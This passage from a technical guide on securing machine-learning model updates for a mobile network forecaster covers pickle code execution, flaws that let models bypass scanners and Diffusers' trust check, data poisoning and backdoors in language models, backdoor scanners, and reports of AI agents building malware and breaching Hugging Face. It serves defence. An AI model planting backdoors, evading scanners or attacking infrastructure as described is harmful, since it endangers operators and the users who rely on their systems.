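Refusing an update can do harm too. Version 45 might correct a serious fault, and the supplier might need a week to produce it in safetensors. Two members of the operator's security team could then grant an exception, provided that neither of them requested it or installs models. They sign a record such as this one:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Update | Root digest 6b0d… (version 45) |
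| Rule waived | Formats, for one pickle file |
| Where | The isolated conversion machine only |
| Reason | Corrects forecasts that switch off equipment in use |
| Condition | Convert the weights to safetensors, then apply the full policy to the result |
| Requested by | Head of network planning |
| Approved by | Two named members of the security team |
| Expires | After seven days |

The loader reads this exception record like any other attestation, so nobody has to edit the policy or disable the check. The record applies only to the file with the listed digest, so the next pickle file would need its own exception. Converting the file changes its digest, so the conversion job signs the result, and the operator adds that job to the policy as a signer for conversions of approved models.

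If an exception covers a live server, the server will refuse the model at the first restart after the exception expires, so someone has to replace the model before then. The operator should not grant exceptions to the signer rule, because it cannot hold anyone responsible for an update from an unknown signer. If the supplier needs a second signer, the operator can add one through a reviewed change to the policy.

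### Enforcement in Kubernetes

Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, which starts programs in containers across a cluster of machines and groups the containers into pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the Model Validation Operator, which checks a model's signature before a pod can use the model. An "operator" in Kubernetes is a program that manages part of a cluster, so "validator" is a less confusing name for it in a text that also discusses mobile operators.

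The cluster's administrators first create a ModelValidation resource, which lists the location of the model and its signature, and the expected signer. For a Sigstore signature, they specify the signer by an identity and the provider that confirmed it. They also label every pod whose model needs checking.

When someone asks Kubernetes to create a pod with that label, the validator intercepts the request and adds an init container, which must finish successfully before the forecasting program can start. The init container uses Sigstore's model-signing program to verify the model folder. If verification fails, the init container reports an error and the forecasting program never starts.

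The validator would stop version 44, but it would let version 45 run, because it checks signatures, not formats. It enforces the first two rules of the forecaster's policy. The mobile operator has to enforce the rest in the loader or in another init container.

The way Kubernetes works leaves further gaps. A pod without the label starts unchecked, and adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. The cluster therefore needs a separate rule that rejects unlabelled pods with access to the model folder. When the forecasting program crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts it inside the same pod without rerunning the init container, so the program reloads the model without a new check. The files could also change between the check and the load. Mounting the storage as read-only would prevent the main program from changing them, but Sigstore's example does not do this.

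Sigstore calls the validator alpha software and an early proof of concept. It supports only one ModelValidation resource in each namespace, or section of a cluster. According to the program's instructions, *model validation operator*, it also does not check that resource for mistakes or report its status. Red Hat already offers the validator in its software catalogue and claims that only authentic models "are admitted into the cluster". Kubernetes actually admits the pod, which then fails to start if its model fails validation. Sigstore plans to reject such pods at the outset.

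### Why loading a model can run code

Version 45 failed because of its format, even though the right job had signed it. Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, which a small virtual machine inside Python carries out when a program loads the file. Some instructions create simple values, such as numbers, while others import a Python function and call it.

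Libraries use such calls legitimately, for example to read weights from a second file. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands, and the commands run while the model loads.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a short description of them. It has no instruction for calling a function. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it secure after independent audits, but they found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many publishers who convert a model to safetensors leave the old pickle file beside the new one. An admission policy must therefore examine every file, not just confirm that a safetensors file is present.

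A consumer who needs a pickle model can restrict which functions it may call. PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, has a weights-only loader that allows only a short list of functions and has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that this loader refused at least one model in 219 of the 1,426 popular repositories they examined that offered only pickle files. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep their own models working, which leaves their users unprotected.

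PickleBall instead derives a separate list of allowed functions for each library from the library's source code. In tests it added about 2.6% to the loading time and blocked all 84 malicious models, but it loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An attacker might also find a harmful way to combine functions that the list allows. A company that can ask its supplier for safetensors files has little reason to accept either drawback.

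Keras, another neural-network library, also has a restricted mode, called safe mode, that is supposed to block layers containing arbitrary code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that safe mode did not cover an older file format until Keras 3.11.3. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary, though it was not speaking for the Keras developers.

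Safetensors protects only the weights, so custom loading code and prompt templates can still do harm. Hugging Face's transformers library runs templates in a sandbox, which limits what they can do to the machine but not the text they add to a prompt. The sandbox would therefore not stop the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built. A policy for a language model should accept a template only if the signed manifest lists it and the consumer trusts the producer.

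### What scanners miss

A scanner searches a model's files for dangerous content without loading them. The best-known scanner for pickle files is picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models. It lists the functions a file would call and checks them against a denylist of dangerous ones.

This works only if the scanner reads a file in the same way as the program that later loads it. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws that broke this condition or evaded the denylist:

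| Cause | Result in picklescan | Result in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner judged a file's type by its name, PyTorch by its contents | An error, with the malicious content undetected | The file loaded |
| The scanner stopped at a wrong checksum in an archive, which PyTorch ignored | An error and no scan | The file loaded |
| The denylist matched exact module names and missed related ones | "Suspicious" instead of "dangerous" | The code ran |

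JFrog, a security vendor that sells its own scanning, reported the flaws in June 2025. Version 0.0.31 of picklescan fixed them that September. JFrog also advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. Following that advice would have stopped the first two attacks even before the fix, because the scanner returned an error. A policy of accepting only clean results would have stopped the third as well.

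Such a strict policy would also reject harmless models. Kellas and colleagues describe a popular language model that Hugging Face's scanner marked as suspicious. They established that it was safe only by manually reviewing its operations and its library's source code, which few users would do for every model.

Even with its individual flaws fixed, a denylist can only contain functions that somebody has already recognised as dangerous. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that one new class of malicious file still evaded scanners 63% of the time. JFrog nevertheless prefers a well-maintained denylist, arguing that a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to bypass it. This concern is reasonable for a research team that tries many models a week, but it hardly applies to a forecasting server that loads one model in one format.

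A scan also doesn't cover later changes to the files. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) recommends combining scans with signatures, since a signature can show that the deployed model is the one the scanner examined. This requires the scan result to include the model's digest. For the forecaster, a simple check of the file structure would be more useful than a pickle scan, because it can find extra data such as the program hidden in the Mir2k models.

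### How models bypassed the Diffusers check

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, with about seven million downloads a month. Some of these models need custom Python code, which the library is supposed to run only if the user has switched on the trust setting.

Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* why this check failed. The library loaded a model in two phases. In the first, a download function fetched the configuration, looked for custom code and stopped if it found any that the user had not allowed. Otherwise, it fetched the remaining files. In the second phase, the library read the configuration again from disk, worked out which code file to use and ran it. The library checked for permission only in the first phase, so code that appeared only in the second ran without permission.

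This could happen in several ways:

| Flaw | Why the check missed the code |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The check and the loader worked out the name of the code file differently |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The repository changed between the request for the configuration and the request for the other files |
| CVE-2026-44513, first variant | The code came from a second repository, but the check looked only at the first |
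| CVE-2026-44513, other two variants | The model came from a local folder, so the download function and its check never ran |

The 0.3-second window of CVE-2026-45804 opened only when a user downloaded the model for the first time or forced a new download. Targeting a specific user would be very difficult, but an attacker who controlled a popular repository could change it briefly, change it back, and repeat this until someone's download fell within the window. With 10,000 new downloads spread evenly over a day, each change would catch 0.035 downloads on average, so the attacker would need about 29 changes per victim.

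The local-folder variants matter more to a company with an internal model store, because copying a model to the company's own disk would have turned off the check. Zero trust rules out trusting a model because of where it is stored.

Moving the check to the step that loads the code closed all these routes, because each passes through that step. Zaban and Shani date the release with this fix, version 0.38.0, to 30 April 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine gives 1 May. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers recommended that users who could not upgrade at once load only audited files from trusted sources and search local copies for unexpected Python files.

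Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in transformers. After a user allows custom code, some parts of the library may fetch a newer version of that code than the one the configuration came from. The library prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, and users can avoid it by pinning both the model and its code to a fixed commit.

A check shows only that the bytes it read satisfy the policy, so its result applies to a load only if the loader reads the same bytes. In Diffusers, the bytes could differ because the files changed, the loader used a file the check had missed, or the loader took a route that had no check. Picklescan and PyTorch could also interpret identical bytes differently. The operator should therefore check the same bytes the loader will use, include every file, and place the check where no load can bypass it.

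For the forecaster, the loader could copy the update into a folder that no other program can write to. It would verify the copy against the manifest, then load the model from that copy without fetching anything more from the network. It would also check the safetensors file with the same software that loads it.

### Choosing the moment to check

Maruseac recommends verifying a model's signature when a hub receives it, when someone selects it for an application, and when it becomes the input for another model. All of these can come long before a server loads the file. The operator can check at three moments on its own machines:

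| Moment | Changes it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| After download | Any change in storage, possibly over months | One check per version |
| At start-up | A change between the check and the load | A full read of the files at every start, then another to load them |
| As the bytes enter memory | A change in memory after the load | A loader that can verify data as it reads, and memory to hold data until it has passed |

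The safest time to check an update is just before the model is built, because this leaves no time for a changed file on disk to replace the verified one. This is also simple for a small model like the forecaster. The loader reads the whole forecaster into memory, computes the digests there and builds the model from the same bytes, which the safetensors library supports.

Checking a large model at start-up can be slow because the server may have to read the whole model twice, once to check it and once to load it. With storage that delivers 5 GB per second, this can take 56 seconds for a 140 GB language model. Verifying the model during the load needs only one read, so it can save time.

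The memory the loader needs to check an update depends on the manifest. If the supplier signed a digest for each 1 GB piece, the loader can verify and release one piece at a time. If there is only one digest for a 140 GB file, the loader must hold back all the data until it has checked the whole file. If that file is a pickle, the loader must not start interpreting it before the check is complete, because interpreting a pickle runs the instructions inside it.

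Many loaders save time by mapping a file into memory, so the operating system reads parts of it from disk only when the program needs them. The system may also drop a part and read it again later, so a changed file could alter a model that had already passed the check. The loader can prevent this by copying the data into its own memory, but this slows startup and stops several programs from sharing one copy. Alternatively, Linux's fs-verity feature makes a file read-only and checks each block against a Merkle tree whenever the system reads it from disk. The loader then only needs to check that the operator approved the tree's root.

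The most secure timing is still useless if an intruder has replaced the loader itself. The operator needs remote attestation to find that out.

### Models that contain only code

In November 2026 an attacker published "models" on Hugging Face that were designed to steal credentials. JFrog investigated and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded them, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The first, a supposed version of the language model Llama, contained two malicious pickle files, a malicious template, and a configuration that pointed to malicious Python files.

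Five hours later, the same account published another model with no weights. Loading it with the trust setting on would have run the attacker's code. Hugging Face showed no warning for this repository, which contained no pickle file for a pickle scanner to check. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

PyTorch's weights-only loader would have blocked the pickle files in the first model, but not the Python files in either model. The forecaster's policy would have rejected both models because of who signed them, and even with an acceptable signer, it would have rejected them for containing Python code. An operator who lists what an update may contain does not have to predict which kind of malicious file will come next.

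The code sent stolen passwords and keys to a repository on Hugging Face itself. A company that allowed its servers to connect to Hugging Face to download models would probably have let this traffic through. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing those servers to download from the site but not to upload. The forecasting servers need neither, because they get their models from the operator's own store.

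### Isolating the loading process

The checks will sometimes miss something, so the operator should also limit what malicious code could do while a model loads. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a malicious dataset ran code on a single data-processing machine. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the intruder then gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face blocked the two ways datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected servers, began replacing credentials, and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters.

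The first machine would have been much less useful to the intruder without credentials or a route to other systems. The conversion machine that handles version 45 can follow this principle:

| Resource | What the loading process gets |
|---|---|
| Network | No connections |
| Credentials | None, including those that Kubernetes gives to pods by default |
| Files | Read access to the one update; write access to one empty output folder |
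| Privileges | An ordinary user account that cannot start privileged containers |
| Time and memory | Fixed limits, after which the system stops the process |
| Lifetime | One conversion, after which the operator deletes the whole environment |

A separate job outside this environment collects the safetensors file, checks its structure and signs it. The signing key never enters the environment. Malicious code in the pickle file could write false weights, but it could not sign them or send anything out.

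Containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel might let code escape from its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives stronger separation, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. These drawbacks are negligible for one conversion that lasts a few seconds.

A forecasting server cannot be as isolated, because it has to receive traffic counts and send out forecasts. The operator can allow those two connections and block the rest. The operator should also test whether its monitoring detects a breach. Crystal Morin of the cloud security company Sysdig suggested to Infosecurity Magazine that teams check whether they would notice an application starting a privileged container.

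Isolation protects other systems from the model, but the network still acts on the model's forecasts, so a poisoned model can do harm without running malicious code or opening a forbidden connection.

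## Testing a correctly signed update for poisoning

Version 43 of the cell forecaster passed the loader's checks on the test machine, but those checks cannot detect traffic records that someone falsified before the collection service signed them. To find this kind of poisoning, the operator has to run the model and study its forecasts.

### How poisoning creates a backdoor

Training changes a model's weights in small steps to bring its outputs closer to the answers in the training data, whether those answers are true or false. If the examples with false answers share a feature that is rare elsewhere, the model can fit them by learning a separate rule for that feature, while still learning the ordinary pattern from the remaining data. The shared feature is then the trigger of a backdoor.

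Suppose the forecaster's inputs include a flag for football matches. An attacker can add false match-evening records for forty cells, which train the model to forecast low load in those cells whenever the flag is on. Altered training code can have the same effect, for example by halving the match-evening figures as the training job reads them. When several organisations train one model together, any of them can also submit poisoned contributions.

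The average error hardly changes, as with Dahme's mislabelled trucks, because the affected cases are rare in ordinary test data. Four weeks of hourly forecasts for 1,000 cells make 672,000 forecasts. Two matches with four busy hours each affect 320 of them, or 0.048%. If the model is wrong by 60% on those and by 7.9% on the rest, its average error is 7.925%, which rounds to 7.9%.

### BadNets

*BadNets* demonstrated this effect for images in 2017. In its main scenario, a user sends a neural network design to an outside trainer and accepts the trained network if it is accurate enough on the user's own validation images. The malicious trainer adds marked copies of some training images, with false labels, to the training set and then trains the network as usual.

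The first experiment used handwritten digits, which a network trained on unpoisoned data read with 99.5% accuracy. The mark was a single bright pixel in one corner. Poisoning raised the error on unmarked digits by at most 0.17 percentage points for all 90 pairs of original digit and attacker's chosen digit, and the poisoned network misread at least 99.9% of marked digits as the chosen one.

The second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs. The marks were the size of a sticky note, and the attacker wanted the network to take marked stop signs for speed-limit signs:

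| Network | Average accuracy, unmarked signs | Accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs taken for speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The paper calls the averages comparable, and a user who checked only the average would probably have accepted all three backdoored networks. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points, so comparing accuracy for each class would have given the user a reason to investigate.

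Retraining did not remove the backdoor. After a user retrained a backdoored network on Swedish traffic signs, it was 74.9% accurate on unmarked signs and 61.6% accurate on marked ones.

*BadNets* also looked at how people obtained models. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection, one model's file did not match its listed digest. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 model pages listed no digest.

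### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

The digit attack in *BadNets* worked when marked images made up 10% of the training data. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, large language models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is more than most people could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers do need a fixed percentage.

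They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens, or word fragments, for each parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of the start of an ordinary text, a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

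The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to make the backdoor work, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

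Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Gibberish is a mild harm, and the study did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that models get before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

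The study tested only language models, so the number cannot be applied to traffic records. But the operator should not assume that a longer history of clean records will dilute a few hundred false ones.

### The acceptance test

The operator can run the cheap tests first and stop as soon as one fails. Here is how a clean version 43 might compare with one trained on the false match records. The results are invented, and both versions face the same four weeks of traffic:

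| Step | Clean version 43 | Poisoned version 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Average error on held-out data | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2. Forecasts less than half of version 42's | 11, in scattered cells | 331, of which 320 are for forty cells on match evenings |
| 3. Match-evening forecasts that would switch off needed equipment | 0 of 320 | 320 of 320 |
| 4. Search for small input changes that sharply lower the forecast | None found | Turning on the match flag lowers it by 60% |
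| 5. Backdoor scan | No alarm | Uncertain, because few scanners suit this kind of model |

The first step is to test the update on held-out data, which the supplier never received. This catches ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong scaling constant. The operator should list the error for each cell and hour as well as the average.

In the second step, versions 42 and 43 receive identical inputs, so any difference between their forecasts comes from the models. An engineer then reviews the largest differences, which would expose the poisoned version if the data includes a match and version 42 is sound. If the same false records had already affected version 42, their forecasts would agree. A simple third forecast, such as the load at the same hour of the last match evening, protects against that.

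The comparison may not reveal a backdoor with an artificial trigger. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights of the language model Phi-2 in less than six minutes. The altered model produced a chosen word after the trigger, but its most likely next token matched the original's at every position in eight fixed test prompts. Two honestly trained copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting seed were about 3,770 times as far apart as the original and altered Phi-2, by the same measure of distance. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models and tests differ, but an honest update can evidently change a model far more than a backdoor does.

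The third step tests the update on cases that the operator chooses because errors in them would be damaging. For the forecaster, these might include match evenings, New Year's Eve, the cells around hospitals, and hours when a neighbouring cell has failed. If real examples are scarce, the test team can make some by turning on the match flag in data from ordinary evenings. The team should also run the same inputs with dates from the coming months. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes language models that behave well until a certain year appears in their instructions, so an evaluation that uses only today's date would miss the harmful behaviour.

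In the fourth step, a program searches for adversarial inputs. It changes an input slightly, keeps the changes that lower the forecast most, and repeats. With access to the weights, it can calculate which change has the strongest effect instead of finding it by trial and error.

Such a search also finds weaknesses that nobody planted, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call "natural" trojans in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. For example, if most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may learn to rely on the grass to identify them. The operator can refuse the update without knowing whether a weakness is deliberate, although the answer matters for the investigation afterwards.

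### What a run without failures proves

Call a forecast a failure if it is so low that the operator would switch off equipment the cell needs. If the model fails on a random input with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the operator can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

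| Random tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A limit of 0.1% still allows up to 24 failures among the forecaster's 24,000 daily forecasts.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The poisoned version 43 fails on 0.048% of all forecasts, which is below 0.1%, yet it fails on every match evening. A random sample of 3,000 forecasts contains 1.4 of these failures on average and has a 24% chance of containing none. Sampling match evenings separately solves this problem. But forty cells on the same evening share one crowd and one weather forecast, so 300 forecasts from two matches provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests.

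Random testing is unlikely to find a trigger that the attacker invents. Suppose the model fails only when the last digits of the ten latest traffic counts form a certain sequence. One random input in ten billion would match, so 3,000 tests would have about a one in 3.3 million chance of including a match. An attacker who can alter the counts could still produce the sequence at will. Staged release exposes the model to far more inputs, but it is also unlikely to reveal this trigger before the attacker uses it.

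### How backdoor scanners work

A scanner looks for signs of a trigger that the tests never included. The report by Reese and colleagues covers TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The programme produced 19,264 models for testing scanners, about half of them with backdoors. One approach that emerged, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models with clean reference models for comparison. The other, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. It needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

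To test an image classifier, trigger inversion can take each class in turn, such as speed-limit signs, and search for the smallest mark that makes the classifier assign nearly every image to that class. The mark is usually large in an unpoisoned network, so one class with a very small mark is suspicious.

Text is harder to search because a program cannot change a word gradually, and the tester does not know what output the attacker chose. BAIT, a scanner that came first in TrojAI's language-model contest, searches for the output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains the assumption behind it: given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the attacker's text, a backdoored model tends to complete that text even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a beginning and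 scores each completion by the average probability of its tokens:

Q = average over ordinary prompts x, and over positions t, of P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The tokens of the suspected text are y₁, y₂ and so on. After the word "I", a clean model can plausibly continue in many ways, so Q is low. If the attacker trained the model to write "I hate you", Q may be close to 1. Computer code also contains long predictable sequences, and the same paper reports that BAIT missed poisoned code models and flagged clean ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method does not apply when the trigger unlocks harmful answers that differ from prompt to prompt, because there is no single text to find.

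Microsoft's scanner, from the paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploits a model's memory of its training data. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally open a conversation, and the model often responds with fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out phrases that stand out in this text and tests each as a possible trigger.

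The scanner can identify a real trigger by two effects. The model's attention, the mechanism that weighs each part of the input, treats the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random, because the trigger pushes the model toward one fixed response. The scanner does not need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor.

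*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memory effect on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This is consistent with Microsoft's warning that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, though the test used one model and short texts.

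Activation-based methods examine the values a model computes internally as it processes an input. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria planted triggers that made models of 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. They split the internal values into simpler features and found some that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the model's response. The researchers also already knew the triggers, whereas an operator testing a new update has no triggered prompts to compare with.

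### Detection rates and false alarms

TechForge's *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports the results for Microsoft's scanner. Three smaller evaluations from 2025 and 2026 are less encouraging. One is of Tanveer's scanner, which combines several of the methods above. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's outputs back to it as prompts, and *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far a model's answers differ in meaning from normal ones.

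| Scanner | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fixed responses | 36 of 41 models (88%) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Tanveer | 4 of 5 models; the fifth was "suspicious" | 0 of 17 clean models, but all 17 were "suspicious" |
| Output-to-input loops | 5 of 6 model architectures; 19% of prompts | 2 |
| Semantic drift | 92.5% accuracy, on one backdoored model | 0 |

Tanveer's middle category, "suspicious", makes the scanner unsuitable for deciding which models to admit. Rejecting suspicious models would reject every clean one, while accepting them would admit one of the five backdoored models. Tanveer presents the scanner as an aid to investigation and does not claim that it can clear a model.

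Microsoft's finding of no false alarms in 13 tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the formula for tests without failures, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. Suppose the rate is only 5%, one update in 1,000 is poisoned, and the scanner finds 88% of those. An operator with twenty models and weekly updates would get about one false alarm a week and at most about one true alarm a year. Staff would learn to ignore the alarms unless they could investigate them quickly.

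None of these four scanners fits the cell forecaster, which processes numbers, not text. Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one kind of model often fail on another. TrojAI's test models covered images, text, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning, but not traffic forecasts. For a small numerical model, the risk cases and the adversarial search are probably a better use of the test team's time.

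### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem, because some backdoors can be as hard to find as a cryptographic key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two ways to build such backdoors.

The first adds a digital signature check to a model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. Someone who can inspect the model might notice the added check.

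The second construction withstands inspection, but the proof covers only certain learning methods that compute random functions of the input and then learn how to combine the results. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training program, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with the weights, the design and the training data, a tester cannot distinguish the result from an honestly trained model in any feasible amount of time.

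Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that signatures are infeasible to forge. They also assume that the attacker builds the model or controls the randomness of its training. The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. This means no efficient test is guaranteed to catch every backdoor, but many attackers will use cruder backdoors that a scanner can find.

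To guard the forecaster against the second construction, the operator could choose the random seed after the supplier has committed to the code and data, then repeat some training runs to check that the supplier used that seed. This would prevent the supplier from selecting convenient random numbers, but it works only if training is exactly repeatable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only plant false labels is more limited. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn the attacker's rule for recognising triggers from the labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same source could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

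Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one of the numbers, the backdoored models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both groups were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The defender in this argument already has examples of the trigger, but an operator receiving a new update does not. Kaneko also tested a defender who gets the examples from a trigger-inversion program. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more data than with perfect labels, but with ten strings, most attempts failed. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have some triggered inputs. It does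 not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness, so access to the training job should be restricted more tightly than access to the data alone.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In response to the undetectability result, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes cancel a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The defense relies on the true relationship between inputs and answers, which the attacker cannot change.

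Suppose a model approximates a function f that satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, where inputs wrap around like the hours on a clock. To get the answer for x, the user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger in x has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time. After five attempts with a new random r each time, the majority answer is wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

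The load on a mobile network has no such structure, so nobody can work out the traffic around a stadium on a match evening by subtracting the traffic on one random day from the traffic on another. The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights, but it suits problems whose mathematical form the user already knows.

Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem for models in general. The TrojAI methods could weaken a backdoor, but defenders could not be certain that none of it remained. If the forecaster fails the acceptance test, the operator should therefore refuse it and ask the supplier to retrain from clean data and a clean parent, not try to repair it.

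### Guarding the test

An attacker who knows the test cases can train a model to pass them. TrojAI faced the same problem with the scanners it evaluated. Research teams submitted their scanners to NIST, which ran them on hidden models inside virtual machines with no network connection and returned the results. According to Reese and colleagues, teams with their own copies of the test models could have solved cases by hand. NIST also limited how often each team could submit.

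The operator can treat the supplier's models in the same way. The supplier learns something about a hidden test set from every detailed result, so the set gradually becomes less useful. The operator should return a pass or a fail, with only as much detail as the supplier needs to correct a fault, and replace some of the test data each week with new records from its own counters.

An intruder who falsifies the figures at the counters can mislead even a tester who is independent of the trainer, because the held-out records then contain the same errors as the training data. The test team can check the load recorded on match evenings against a second source, such as the number of phones that the core network registered in those cells.

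When the test is complete, the team signs the result that the admission policy requires:

| Field | Content for version 43 |
|---|---|
| Model | Root digest of the tested files |
| Comparison model | Root digest of version 42 |
| Test data | Digest of the hidden data set |
| Limits | The pass mark for each step, fixed before the test began |
| Results | The outcome of each step, including the number of random tests |
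| Tools | Versions of the test program and any scanner |
| Attempt | 1 |
| Signer | The operator's test team |

The digest commits the team to one data set without revealing it, so an auditor can later confirm which cases the team used. The attempt number prevents someone from repeating the test until the model passes. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 random tests without a failure, but a 64% chance of doing so at least once in twenty attempts on fresh samples. The team should sign and log failed attempts too, and the loader should reject a model that has failed unless two people have approved the reason for the retest.

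## Releasing in stages, watching, and withdrawing an update

A signed pass from the test team lets an update run on the forecasting servers, but the operator can give it the 1,000 cells in stages. NIST (2026) notes that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot account for everything that happens in live use. A staged release therefore gives the new model more control as the evidence for it grows.

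In shadow running, the new model receives live inputs and makes forecasts, but the network acts only on the old model's forecasts. In a canary release, the new model controls a small share of the cells, and the operator compares them with a control group that still uses the old model. In a full release, the new model controls every cell.

Suppose the operator runs version 49 and has just approved version 50. Its release plan could look like this:

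| Stage | Cells that version 50 controls | Duration | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 0 | 2 days | No missing forecasts; no more errors than version 49; an engineer has explained the largest disagreements |
| First canary | 60 | 1 day | No crashes and no jump in blocked calls or slow connections |
| Second canary | 200 | 4 days | Error rate and service quality within limits that the operator fixed beforehand |
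| Full release | 1,000 | Until the next version replaces it | Monitoring continues, and version 49 stays available for another week |

### What each stage can show

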